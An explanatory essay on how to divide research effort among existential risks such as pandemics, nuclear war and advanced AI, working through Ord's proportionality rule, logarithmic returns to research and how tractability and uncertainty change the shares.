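# Dividing research effort among existential risks by their size and tractability

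## The rule and the question it answers

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Governments, foundations and researchers have limited money and time for reducing these risks, so they have to decide how much to spend on each. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that if the risks are equally tractable, or if nobody knows which is more tractable, each should receive effort in proportion to its share of the total risk. He called this the Principle of Proportionality. Under it, a risk that makes up half of the total gets half of the world's effort to reduce existential risks.

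### Which outcomes count

In *The Precipice* Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds. Humanity could die out, civilisation could collapse everywhere and never recover, or civilisation could survive but remain stuck in a terrible form. All three are permanent. A nuclear war that killed billions of people but left survivors able to rebuild would not count, and Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, terrible as they would be. The same war would count if no later generation could reverse the collapse that followed.

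Other writers count different events as existential catastrophes. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that everyone takes an existential risk to be a risk of an existential catastrophe, but that usage is neither clear nor uniform on which events qualify. A looser definition includes more scenarios, probably adding more for nuclear war and climate change than for asteroids, and so changes every risk's share of research effort.

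### Size, effort, tractability and neglectedness

The size of a risk is how much it contributes to the total probability of existential catastrophe over a stated period, usually the next hundred years. Ord, for example, put the risk from AI at about 10 percent in a podcast interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, episode #72).

A risk's contribution to the total differs a little from its own probability, because an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If two independent risks are 10 and 5 percent, the total is 14.5 percent, since humanity survives both with probability 0.90 × 0.95. Removing the first would lower the total by 9.5 points and removing the second would lower it by 4.5, a ratio of 2.1 to 1 rather than the 2 to 1 ratio of their probabilities. The difference hardly matters when risks are small, but it matters when they are large. With risks of 90 and 10 percent, removing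 the first would lower the total by 81 points and removing the second would lower it by 1 point. A risk's contribution also depends on its correlation with other risks, and Ord expects most pairs to have some positive correlation. If a small risk tends to strike in the same circumstances as a large one, removing the small one lowers the total by less than its probability would imply.

Some dangers do not belong on the list because they are risk factors, which make other catastrophes more likely. Ord puts war between great powers in this group and estimates that it adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the century. Listing it beside nuclear war and engineered pandemics would count part of the same danger twice, and the shares would add up to more than the total.

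The sizes of the risks also change over time. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them, and that the risk of nuclear war had risen since the Russian invasion of Ukraine. A division of effort that matched the risks of 2020 would need revision because of these changes alone.

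Effort is the money or researcher time that people put into reducing a risk, such as a million dollars for vaccine research or a year of an epidemiologist's work. It is an input, so it is easy to count but somewhat crude. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a list of queries and objections to the part of the book that contains the rule, gives the example of two pandemic-preparedness projects that count as equal effort because each costs a million dollars, but that differ greatly in what they achieve.

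Tractability is the fraction of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. If doubling the world's spending on pandemic preparedness would remove a tenth of the risk from pandemics, the tractability of that risk is one tenth per doubling. Tractability can be very low. According to Wiblin and colleagues, drawing on Ord's book, every method proposed so far for deflecting asteroids would fail against one large enough to cause human extinction, so doubling the spending on those methods alone would not reduce the risk from asteroids of that size.

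Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees in 2020 and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Comparing risks can also show neglect. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts investment in climate change at more than ten times the investment in engineered pandemics.

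Together with importance, which is the value of solving the whole problem, tractability and neglectedness form a framework that many people in the effective altruism movement use to choose between causes. (Ord helped to start the movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.) Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, puts the idea in everyday terms: look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because an extra person can achieve most there. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* sets out a more exact version, in which the three factors are ratios that multiply:

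good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ percent of problem solved) × (percent of problem solved ÷ percent increase in effort) × (percent increase in effort ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the intermediate units and gives the marginal return, which is the benefit of the next unit of effort. Neglectedness matters because the same sum is a larger proportional increase for a problem that has received little money. An extra million dollars raises effort by 10 percent on a problem that receives 10 million, and by 0.1 percent on one that receives a billion. If the two problems are equally important and equally tractable, the million does a hundred times as much good on the first.

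### What the rule tells people to do

Ord starts with the marginal question of where an additional bundle of time or money would reduce total risk the most. The three factors answer it for the world's present spending. He then asks how a planner who could set everyone's spending at once should divide it. He answers, on page 182, that every risk should then receive resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". This rule applies to the world portfolio, the division of everyone's effort taken together. Neglectedness is no longer an input, because the planner decides how much each risk receives. Size and tractability remain, and the rule's two conditions account for tractability.

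The first condition is that the risks really are equally tractable, and the second is that nobody has any idea which risk is more tractable, and so nobody has grounds for favouring one over another. The second condition is demanding, because it fails as soon as someone has a fair reason to think that one risk is more tractable than another, even if they can't say by how much. Ord warns earlier in the book that even perfectly accurate probabilities would contain no information about how tractable or neglected the risks are. He credits the rule to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to divide effort among problems of unknown difficulty.

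The second condition invites an objection, which *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* raises briefly. If nobody knows which risks are tractable, perhaps a substantial part of the budget should go to finding out, or to making the risks more tractable. This seems right, since ignorance about tractability is a reason for proportional shares only while it lasts, and research can sometimes shorten it. But the objection doesn't settle how to divide the rest of the budget.

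Nobody controls the world portfolio, so Ord adds that each person or group should use its resources to bring the world's division closer to the ideal one, rather than copy the ideal division on a small scale. Suppose that risks A, B and C contribute 6, 3 and 1 percentage points to a total risk of 10 percent, and that the world spends 100 million dollars a year on them. The rule assigns 60 million to A, 30 million to B and 10 million to C. If actual spending is 50, 10 and 40 million, a donor with one more million should give all of it to B, which receives only a third of its ideal amount, even though A is twice as large. Ord expects that individuals and small groups will usually do best by concentrating on a single risk, while the world as a whole should spread its effort.

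The rule divides a budget but doesn't determine how large the budget should be, which depends on information the rule doesn't use. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones multiplies three quantities: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. With deliberately cautious figures of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the product is 1.8 percent, roughly the share of national income to spend. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on AI risk alone is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. Where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount can be zero. Someone who accepts these results and someone who would spend a hundredth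 as much could still agree on what fraction of the money should go to AI risk.

### Why probability can stand in for importance

The importance of an existential risk is the value of removing it, which is its probability multiplied by the loss if it occurs. The rule can use probability alone if the loss is the same for every risk, because the loss then cancels out of the shares. If *p* is a risk's contribution to the total probability, *P* is the total and *L* is the common loss, the risk's share of the total expected loss is *pL* ÷ *PL*, which equals *p* ÷ *P* whatever the value of *L*. People who disagree about the worth of the distant future can therefore agree about the shares.

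Under Ord's definition, treating all existential catastrophes as equal losses is a reasonable approximation. Each of his three kinds of catastrophe rules out nearly everything humanity could have become, and he describes the lasting dystopia as a world "with little or no value", which makes it close to extinction in value. The approximation is weakest for futures full of suffering, which could be worse than extinction. If one risk threatened such a future and another threatened extinction, the first would deserve more research effort than its probability alone justifies.

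Another difficulty is that the rule leaves out harm short of existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would add nothing to the size of pandemic risk unless it also endangered humanity's long-term potential. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* suggests that such harm should count too, at least for people whose values give more weight to the present. For them, counting it would raise the priority of nuclear war and pandemics relative to risks that rarely cause these lesser disasters.

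### Two simpler rules

Two other, simpler ways to divide the budget are to give every risk an equal share and to spend everything on the largest risk. The results for the three invented risks and the budget of 100 million dollars are as follows.

| Risk | Size (percentage points) | Equal shares | Proportional rule | Everything on the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $33 million | $60 million | $100 million |
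| B | 3 | $33 million | $30 million | $0 |
| C | 1 | $33 million | $10 million | $0 |

An advantage of equal shares is that they require no probability estimates, which are very uncertain for existential risks. If the risks were about the same size, the proportional rule would lead to equal shares anyway. But equal shares depend on how the risks are listed. Splitting "pandemics" into "natural pandemics" and "engineered pandemics" almost doubles the effort on pandemics, although the danger has not changed. Proportional shares avoid this problem because the sizes of the two parts add up to the size of the whole.

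The first people to work on a problem can usually pick the cheapest improvements, so the hundredth million dollars spent on the largest risk, A, may well achieve less than the first million spent on a smaller risk, B. If returns didn't diminish in this way and the risks were equally tractable, it would be right to put the whole budget on A. Putting everything on the largest risk is also unstable, because a small change in the estimates can move the whole budget. If A stands at 5.1 percent and B at 4.9, lowering the first estimate and raising the second by 0.2 points would move all the money to B, while proportional shares would hardly change.

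The proportional rule is right only if every doubling of effort on a risk brings the same benefit, however much effort came before, and if that benefit is, as far as anyone can tell, the same fraction of each risk's size. The catastrophes must also be about equally destructive, and the estimates of their probability must be good enough to use in dividing a budget.

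## Why logarithmic returns lead to proportional shares

Effort has logarithmic returns when every doubling of effort brings the same benefit, just as a logarithm rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. Proportional shares follow from this assumption in a few lines of algebra. It is harder to tell whether the assumption is true, and other assumptions lead to very different shares.

### The derivation

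Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the sizes of the risks, and x₁, x₂ and so on the effort that goes to each. Suppose that every doubling of effort on a risk removes the same fraction of it, and that this fraction is the same for all the risks. If the fraction is a tenth, doubling the effort on a risk of 10 percentage points lowers total risk by 1 point, whether the doubling is from 5 researchers to 10 or from 50 to 100. The benefit of the effort on each risk is then proportional to its size times the logarithm of the effort, plus a constant that doesn't affect the decision. A planner with a total effort of X therefore has to

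maximise w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + w₃ log x₃ + …, subject to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = X.

The marginal return on a risk is the slope of its term in this sum, which is proportional to w ÷ x. If w₁ ÷ x₁ were larger than w₂ ÷ x₂, moving a little effort from the second risk to the first would lower total risk, so the division could not be the best one. At the best division, w ÷ x must have the same value for every risk. Effort is then the same multiple of size everywhere, and because the efforts must add up to X, each risk receives

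x = X × w ÷ W,

where W is the sum of all the sizes. This is the proportional rule. The logarithm flattens as effort grows, which guarantees that the solution is a maximum and not a minimum.

If three risks have sizes of 10, 3 and 1 percentage points and the world has 140 researchers, proportional shares give ten researchers to each of the 14 points. The risks therefore receive 100, 30 and 10 researchers. One more researcher would be equally useful on any of them, since 10 ÷ 100, 3 ÷ 30 and 1 ÷ 10 all equal one tenth.

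If every doubling of the researchers on a risk removes a tenth of it, this division leaves total risk 0.69 points lower than equal shares of about 47 researchers each. The largest risk is 1.10 points lower because it has more than twice as many researchers, while the other two are 0.19 and 0.22 points higher. Moderate mistakes about the size of a risk make much less difference. A planner who believed that the second risk was 6 points instead of 3 would assign about 82, 49 and 8 researchers, and total risk would be only 0.09 points higher than at the best division. Near that division, one more researcher would lower any of the three risks by almost the same amount, so assigning a few to the wrong risk does little harm.

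Marginal returns should be equal across risks even if returns aren't logarithmic. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) derives this condition for policymakers with a fixed budget, assuming only that spending lowers each risk at a diminishing rate and that every risk receives some funding. Adding the assumption that returns are logarithmic makes the shares proportional.

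Both results assume that each unit of effort works on only one risk, so the planner's sum leaves out any effect on the others. A reader who posted a summary of Alexandrie and Eden's chapter objected that a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chances of a mild epidemic, a catastrophic pandemic and an extinction-level pandemic all at once. Effort can also address more than one existential risk. For example, a way of growing food without sunlight could help survivors of either a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption.

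Ord's rule also applies when nobody knows which risk is more tractable. Suppose that doubling the effort removes 5 percent of one risk and 15 percent of another, but nobody can tell which is which. The expected fraction removed is 10 percent for both. Since the fraction multiplies the logarithm, the expected benefit depends only on the fraction's average, and the planner should divide the effort as if both risks fell by 10 percent per doubling.

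### Very small amounts of effort

Returns cannot be purely logarithmic when effort is near zero. A logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, so the first hour of work on a neglected risk would be infinitely valuable, and every risk, however small, would have to receive some effort.

Chiani (2010), in *How to use our talents based on Information Theory*, solves a related problem with a curve that starts at zero. A person has limited time to divide among activities such as playing the piano and proving theorems. The result of each activity is log(1 + at), where t is the time spent on it and a is the person's aptitude. Chiani compares the best plan to pouring water into a container with an uneven bottom, which is deepest where aptitude is greatest. Plenty of water covers the whole bottom, but a little collects only at the deepest point. A person with little time should therefore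 do only what they are best at, and drop any activity for which their aptitude is below a threshold.

Suppose the benefit from work on each of the three risks is its size times log(1 + x ÷ 20), where x is the number of researchers working on it. This is almost a straight line for the first few researchers and close to a logarithm once there are many more than 20. By the same method, the best division of 140 researchers is now about 118, 22 and 0. With 1,400 researchers it is about 1,023, 293 and 84, which is close to the proportional shares of 1,000, 300 and 100. So the best division of a small budget may give nothing to a small risk, even if returns are logarithmic over most of the range.

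### Deriving the logarithm from axioms

Some writers have tried to show that the logarithm is the only reasonable curve. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026), a preprint about how any agent with a goal should divide a limited resource, makes three main assumptions: returns diminish, the contributions of separate activities add up, and changing the unit of the resource changes total value only by a constant. These assumptions imply that total value must take the form of the sum that the planner maximised above, which leads to proportional shares.

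Qian acknowledges that the logarithmic result depends mostly on the assumption about units, and that a parallel assumption about adding to the resource, instead of rescaling it, would make returns linear. The assumption is also stronger than the reasonable requirement that the best division be the same whether people count effort in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Other curves meet that requirement too. If returns follow the square root of effort, changing the unit multiplies every benefit by the same number, so the best division stays the same. The axioms therefore don't establish that returns to research are logarithmic.

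Qian also derives the logarithm from gambling, following a result that Kelly published in 1956. A gambler who reinvests all winnings over a long series of horse races grows richest by betting on each horse a share of the money equal to its chance of winning. The algebra is the same as in the proportional rule, but the reason for the logarithm is different, because the gambler's money multiplies from race to race, whereas progress against one existential risk doesn't multiply the budget for the others.

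### One problem of unknown difficulty

A more relevant reason to expect logarithmic returns is that nobody knows how hard many of these problems are. In posts from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked how to set priorities among problems whose difficulty is unknown even to the nearest power of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an old question about prime numbers), producing a machine superintelligence and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner could estimate its cost fairly well.

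The model assumes that each problem has a difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem completely. Few real projects are so abrupt, but a planner who doesn't know D has to average over its possible values, and the average result rises smoothly with spending.

The shape of the curve depends on how the planner spreads probability over the possible difficulties. Cotton-Barratt offers a rough test of real ignorance: there should be no amount X for which the planner thinks that D has more than a 30 percent chance of lying between X and 10X. The probability then has to stretch over more than three orders of magnitude. The simplest way to do this is to spread it evenly, so that D is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If a is the lowest plausible difficulty and b the highest, the chance of success by the time effort reaches z is

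log(z ÷ a) ÷ log(b ÷ a).

Suppose a problem might take anything from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, and the chance of having solved it is 25 percent after 10 researcher-years, 50 percent after 100 and 75 percent after 1,000. Each doubling of the total work adds about 7.5 percentage points, whatever the starting point. Before the work begins, the hundredth researcher-year has about a 0.11 percent chance of being the one that solves the problem, and the thousandth has a tenth of that chance.

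If a solution would remove a risk of size w, the expected reduction in risk is w times the chance of success. Apart from constants, this is w log z, so the planner is again maximizing the sum that leads to proportional shares. This requires the range of plausible difficulties to span the same number of orders of magnitude for every risk, but the ranges can start at different points. Two equally large risks deserve the same effort even if one might take 1 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve and the other 10 to 100,000, provided the effort is enough to enter both ranges. The second range is ten times higher, but this only lowers the expected reduction in risk by a constant, so the next doubling of effort is worth the same on both problems.

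Failure changes the calculation somewhat, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. After 100 researcher-years without a solution, the planner can rule out the easier half of the range, so the next researcher-year's chance of success is about 0.22 percent, twice the original figure. As failures accumulate, returns fall a little more slowly than the simple curve implies. Suppose each of the three risks is such a problem, and the planner always assigns the next researcher-year to the risk with the largest expected reduction. If none has been solved after 140 researcher-years, the largest risk will have received about 109 of them instead of 100.

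Cotton-Barratt also considers a planner who knows nothing about the scale of a problem. After effort z has failed, this planner should expect the difficulty to follow a Pareto distribution, in which very hard cases are unlikely but never negligible. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then α ÷ z, where the constant α describes how quickly the probability of harder cases falls. If α is the same for every risk, proportional shares remain best even as failures accumulate. But the Pareto distribution implies that every problem can eventually be solved and that success could come at any minute, which is often plainly false. There is also no obvious way to find α by reasoning alone, although Cotton-Barratt hopes that the history of solved problems might help.

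An even spread over orders of magnitude is only an approximation, and a poor one when people know something definite about the cost. If a project includes a routine part that costs 1,000 units and a part of unknown difficulty, it can't succeed on less than 1,000 units, but success may be quite likely soon after that. If a slow but certain method costs 100,000, the chance of success jumps when spending reaches that amount. Cotton-Barratt excludes engineering problems that repeat a known task many times, because people can estimate how those scale. Cataloguing asteroids seems closer to this kind of work than to proving a theorem, so the argument from ignorance probably supports logarithmic returns less well for asteroids than for advanced AI.

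### A field of many problems

Most risks involve many problems. Research on pandemics, for example, includes vaccines, disease surveillance and protective equipment, and each of these contains smaller problems. Cotton-Barratt argues that the actual returns to research in such a field should be roughly logarithmic, not just the returns expected by someone who doesn't know how hard the problems are. He calls this the law of logarithmic returns, but he means a law like Moore's law about computer chips, and regards it as a good first approximation.

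The argument assumes that a field contains many separate, one-off problems whose difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems aren't systematically more or less valuable than easier ones. It also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best, since progress would otherwise come in one large jump. Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model for fields where one discovery dominates. That model may be better for AI if a single insight would remove most of the danger.

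Suppose researchers face thirty equally valuable problems and solve the easiest first. Ten of the problems take 1 researcher-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. The first group takes 10 researcher-years in total, the second takes 100 and the third takes 1,000. Each group brings the same benefit as the one before it but takes ten times the effort, so the returns are logarithmic.

Researchers usually know something about the value of problems as well as their difficulty. Cotton-Barratt therefore looks at two extremes. Perfectly informed researchers would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. If difficulties vary much more widely than benefits, these ratios also spread over several orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning applies. Researchers who knew nothing would split their effort equally among all the problems at once. They would solve the easy ones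 first, but would already have made progress on the hard ones by then, so returns would diminish more slowly.

Cotton-Barratt built a numerical model to see how much more slowly the marginal return falls than it would under logarithmic returns. The model had 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal return should halve when total effort rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units. With equal effort on every unsolved problem, it fell only by a factor of about 1.4, because 81 of the problems were solved by then and the remaining effort was concentrated on the last few. With 200 problems, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that the difference matters much in practice, since work in most fields raises new questions faster than it answers old ones.

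The approximation is weakest at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the logarithm implies when a field is young, and lower when it is nearly exhausted. Research on some existential risks is only a few decades old, so its returns could easily be higher than the logarithm implies. Testing whether real fields behave as the theory predicts requires historical data on discoveries and spending.

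### How other curves change the shares

Returns can diminish faster or more slowly than the logarithm implies. The returns exponent, η (the Greek letter eta), measures how fast. For a risk of size w, the marginal return (the benefit of the next unit of effort) is proportional to w ÷ x^η, where x is the effort already spent on that risk. If η is 1, this is the logarithmic case, w ÷ x, and doubling the effort halves the marginal return. If η is 0.5, quadrupling the effort halves it. If η is 2, doubling the effort cuts it to a quarter.

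The best division still makes marginal returns equal, so x^η must be proportional to w, the risk's size. Each risk's share of effort is therefore proportional to w^(1/η). The table applies this formula to the same three risks and 140 researchers, with the results rounded to whole people.

| Returns exponent η | Effort is proportional to | Risk of 10 points | Risk of 3 points | Risk of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
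| 0 (linear returns) | everything on the largest | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | size squared | 127 | 12 | 1 |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | size | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | square root of size | 75 | 41 | 24 |

As the exponent η rises from 0.5 to 2, the number of researchers assigned to the smallest risk rises from 1 to 24. A risk ten times as large as another should get a hundred times the effort at η = 0.5, but only about three times the effort at η = 2. As η grows without limit, the shares become equal. The proportional rule therefore lies on a scale between the two simpler rules, equal shares and everything on the largest risk.

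The result for linear returns holds when the risks are small enough that the reductions add up. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) study how people divide resources when the chances of surviving each risk multiply instead.

The exponent depends on how many mediocre opportunities there are for each excellent one. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works this out for a funder who always takes the best remaining opportunity. ("Isoelastic" describes curves with a constant η.) Suppose the funder starts accepting grants that do half as much good per dollar as its previous minimum. If this doubles the total amount the funder can spend, returns are logarithmic. If it quadruples the amount, η is 0.5, because there is plenty of fairly good work to pay for after the best is gone.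 If it adds only about 41 percent, η is 2.

In a reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt said he was still drawn to his own model for the difficulty of important research breakthroughs. But he thought opportunities to fund research might be different, because there could be a lot of mediocre research available, especially if a funder advertises that it will pay. In that case η could be below 1, and the larger risks would deserve more than proportional shares. The discussion also showed that his example, in which each problem is 5 percent harder than the last, is the logarithmic case of the post's more general model.

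Funders have used more than one value for the exponent. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that in 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy modelled the returns of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, with an exponent of 0.375. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and cited Cotton-Barratt's argument. An exponent of 0.375 would send 134 of the 140 researchers to the largest risk, but it may not apply to research. Distributing more bednets against malaria repeats an activity whose cost-effectiveness is already roughly known, and it is natural for the returns to that activity to fall slowly.

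The formula also assumes that the exponent is the same for every risk. If returns fall more slowly for one risk than for the others, its best share grows as the total budget grows, so no fixed set of shares is right for both small and large budgets.

### Where the rule comes from

Ord states the rule without deriving it. Four participants in a programme for criticising influential texts object to this in *A critique of The Precipice*. They believe the rule originated in an article by Cotton-Barratt. They report that the article is mostly about other rules and offers the proportional rule only as a conjecture, with no formal proof or justification.

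Their description fits the post in which Cotton-Barratt gives the theoretical argument about fields, but this identification is an inference, and Ord may have been crediting him for a conversation. Near the end of that post, Cotton-Barratt considers someone who knows how valuable each problem is but not how difficult. He conjectures that this person should work on all the problems in parallel, with resources in proportion to the benefits of solving them. If the benefit of solving a problem is removing a risk, this is Ord's rule. Cotton-Barratt refers to other posts in the series, on the value of working on problems of unknown difficulty, for the justification.

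One of these, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt 2014), stops one step short of a proof. It describes a single funder who can spend a dollar on research now or save it for a year. If the funder has already spent z, the dollar has a k ÷ z chance of producing a solution this year, where k measures tractability. Having the solution a year earlier is worth B, so the expected benefit of spending the dollar now is kB ÷ z. Saving it earns interest at a rate i, so the funder should keep spending until kB ÷ z falls to i, which happens when total spending reaches kB ÷ i. With an interest rate of 3 percent and a k of one fifteenth, that total is about twice B.

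If k and i are the same for every problem, Cotton-Barratt's formula makes spending on each problem proportional to its benefit, B, though he doesn't compare several problems himself. A fixed budget changes only the return that each problem has to meet, from the interest rate to the return at which the budget runs out.

The book's lack of a proof is therefore a flaw in presentation and gives little reason to doubt the rule, which follows from logarithmic returns by short algebra. Cotton-Barratt himself does not seem to have published a statement and proof of the rule for existential risks. The more damaging objection in *A critique of The Precipice* is to the assumption of equal tractability. The paper argues that some existential risks can be judged much more tractable than others even before close study.

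## How tractability changes the shares

If some risks are more tractable than others, the planner has to multiply each risk's size by its tractability before dividing the effort. Let k be the fraction of a risk that every doubling of effort removes. The derivation of the proportional rule gave every risk the same k, so k cancelled out. When k differs, the marginal return on a risk is proportional to w × k ÷ x, where w is the risk's size and x is the effort it receives. Making this equal for all the risks gives

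x = X × wk ÷ (w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + w₃k₃ + …),

where X is the total effort. The planner therefore treats a risk that is twice as tractable exactly like one that is twice as large. The table shows how 140 researchers should divide among risks of 10, 3 and 1 percentage points when the tractability of one risk changes. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to 140.

| Tractability | Risk of 10 points | Risk of 3 points | Risk of 1 point |
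|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all three | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Middle risk twice as tractable | 82 | 49 | 8 |
| Largest risk half as tractable | 78 | 47 | 16 |
| Middle risk ten times as tractable | 34 | 102 | 3 |
| Smallest risk ten times as tractable | 61 | 18 | 61 |

Ignoring a twofold difference in tractability does little harm. Suppose each doubling of the researchers working on a risk removes a fifth of the middle risk and a tenth of the other two. Moving from 100, 30 and 10 researchers to 82, 49 and 8 then lowers total risk by only 0.12 points. If the difference is tenfold, so that a doubling removes a fifth of the middle risk but only a fiftieth of the others, moving from the same starting point to 34, 102 and 3 lowers total risk by 0.72 points. Estimates of tractability are therefore useful mainly for finding severalfold differences, and rough estimates may be good enough for that.

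### Cheap problems and tractable problems

If returns are logarithmic, the shares don't change just because a problem takes less effort to solve, which is often all people mean in everyday speech when they call a problem tractable. Suppose better laboratory equipment lets one pandemic researcher do the work of five. The benefit of x researchers becomes wk log(5x), which equals wk log 5 + wk log x. The first term doesn't depend on x, so the marginal return is still wk ÷ x.

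Two effects cancel here. An extra researcher does five times as much work, but the field has already had five times as much work done, so each further unit of work brings a fifth of the benefit.

Cost cancels out exactly only when returns are logarithmic. If the returns exponent η is 0.5, returns diminish slowly, and a fivefold drop in cost multiplies the best amount of effort, relative to the other risks, by five. If η is 2, the same drop reduces that relative amount to about 45 percent of its previous level, because the cheaper work soon uses up the good opportunities. Cost also matters when budgets are very small, because a field that should get nothing at first may be worth funding once its costs fall.

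For a one-off problem of unknown difficulty, tractability depends on how many doublings the range of plausible difficulties covers. If a problem will take between 10 and 100 researcher-years, each doubling of work within that range has about a 30 percent chance of solving it. The chance falls to about 7.5 percent per doubling if the range is 1 to 10,000 researcher-years, even though the problem could turn out to be much easier.

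### What the ignorance condition assumes

When nobody knows which risk is more tractable, only the expected value of k matters. Proportional shares are right if that value is the same for every risk, even when the planner knows more about some risks than others. Suppose doubling the effort on pandemics would certainly remove 10 percent of that risk, while doubling the effort on AI would remove either 1 percent or 19 percent of AI risk, with equal probability. The expected fraction is 10 percent for both, so being less sure about the tractability of AI risk isn't in itself a reason to put less effort into it.

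Uncertainty about how much work a problem needs has a different effect, because it changes k. If the plausible amounts of work span eight orders of magnitude instead of four, each doubling of effort adds about 3.8 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5. Someone who is much less certain how much work AI safety needs than how much pandemic prevention needs therefore has a reason to give AI safety less than its proportional share.

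The condition also assumes that size and tractability are unrelated, which may be false for AI. Advanced AI could well be hardest to control in the circumstances where it is most dangerous. Suppose the risk from AI is equally likely to be 18 points or 2 points, and a doubling of effort would remove 5 percent of the larger risk or 15 percent of the smaller one. The expected reduction per doubling is then 0.6 points. Multiplying the average size (10 points) by the average tractability (10 percent) would give 1 point, which is too high because it ignores that effort removes a smaller share of the risk when the risk is larger. If the other two risks have a tractability of 10 percent, the best division is 84, 42 and 14 researchers instead of 100, 30 and 10.

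Ord suggests a link between a risk's size and its tractability in an endnote to *The Precipice*. His heuristic is that multiplying the odds of an event by a given factor takes about the same resources whatever the starting odds. The same resources would then reduce risks near 50 percent by the most percentage points.

*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, contains a formula based on the same idea. If a unit of effort shifts the logarithm of the odds by a fixed amount α, it changes a probability p by about α × p × (1 − p). As a fraction of the risk, this is α × (1 − p). For risks of 10, 3 and 1 percent, 1 − p is 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, so the three are almost equally tractable. If the unit of effort is a doubling, the best division is about 98, 32 and 11 researchers, which is close to proportional shares.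 Ord's heuristic therefore supports his rule as long as every risk is small. But the heuristic makes a large difference for pessimists, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 90 percent should expect a doubling of effort to lower it by 0.09α, the same amount as someone who puts it at 10 percent.

The essay also considers what happens when nobody knows the underlying probability. It compares two city councils that seem equally likely to a campaigner to pass or reject a bill. In one, the members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what the mayor decided. Lobbying is worth more in the first council.

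The expected change is α[p̄(1 − p̄) − V], where p̄ is the average of the possible probabilities and V is their variance, which measures how far apart they are. If the probability is known to be 50 percent, the expected change is 0.25α. If it is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, the expected change falls to 0.09α. Forethought applies the formula to humanity's chance of a mostly great future, assuming it survives, and finds that uncertainty makes trying to improve that chance about 60 percent less valuable. The essay suggests a smaller reduction for survival itself, for which there is more evidence, such as past nuclear near misses.

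### Cotton-Barratt's formula

In the 2014 essay that stops one step short of proving the proportional rule, Cotton-Barratt also shows how to put a number on tractability. Let z be the total work on a problem so far, y some larger total, and p the probability of a solution by the time the total reaches y. If that probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude between z and y, tractability is

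p ÷ ln(y ÷ z),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a solution by the time total work reaches a hundred times its present level. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, tractability is 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or 0.11. Multiplying by ln 2, which is about 0.69, converts this into the chance of success per doubling, which is 7.5 percent.

Cotton-Barratt uses nuclear fusion as an example, with round figures for illustration. He assumes that the world spends 5 billion dollars a year on fusion research, that a working reactor would be worth 1,000 billion a year, and that the chance of success is 50 percent by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as today. An extra dollar now brings the solution slightly closer. If funding grows steadily, that dollar's expected benefit is roughly the annual benefit divided by annual spending, times tractability, which gives 200 × 0.11,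 or about 22 dollars. He took this as a sign that society may be investing far too little in fusion.

The calculation assumes that other funders don't react to the extra dollar, that the solution arrives all at once, and that the benefit has the same present value whenever it arrives. Cotton-Barratt thought that simplifications like these would usually cause no more than a two- or threefold error. For an existential risk, p also has to be the chance of finding the solution in time. A vaccine that arrives after an extinction-level pandemic is useless, whereas a reactor that arrives a year late is still useful in every later year.

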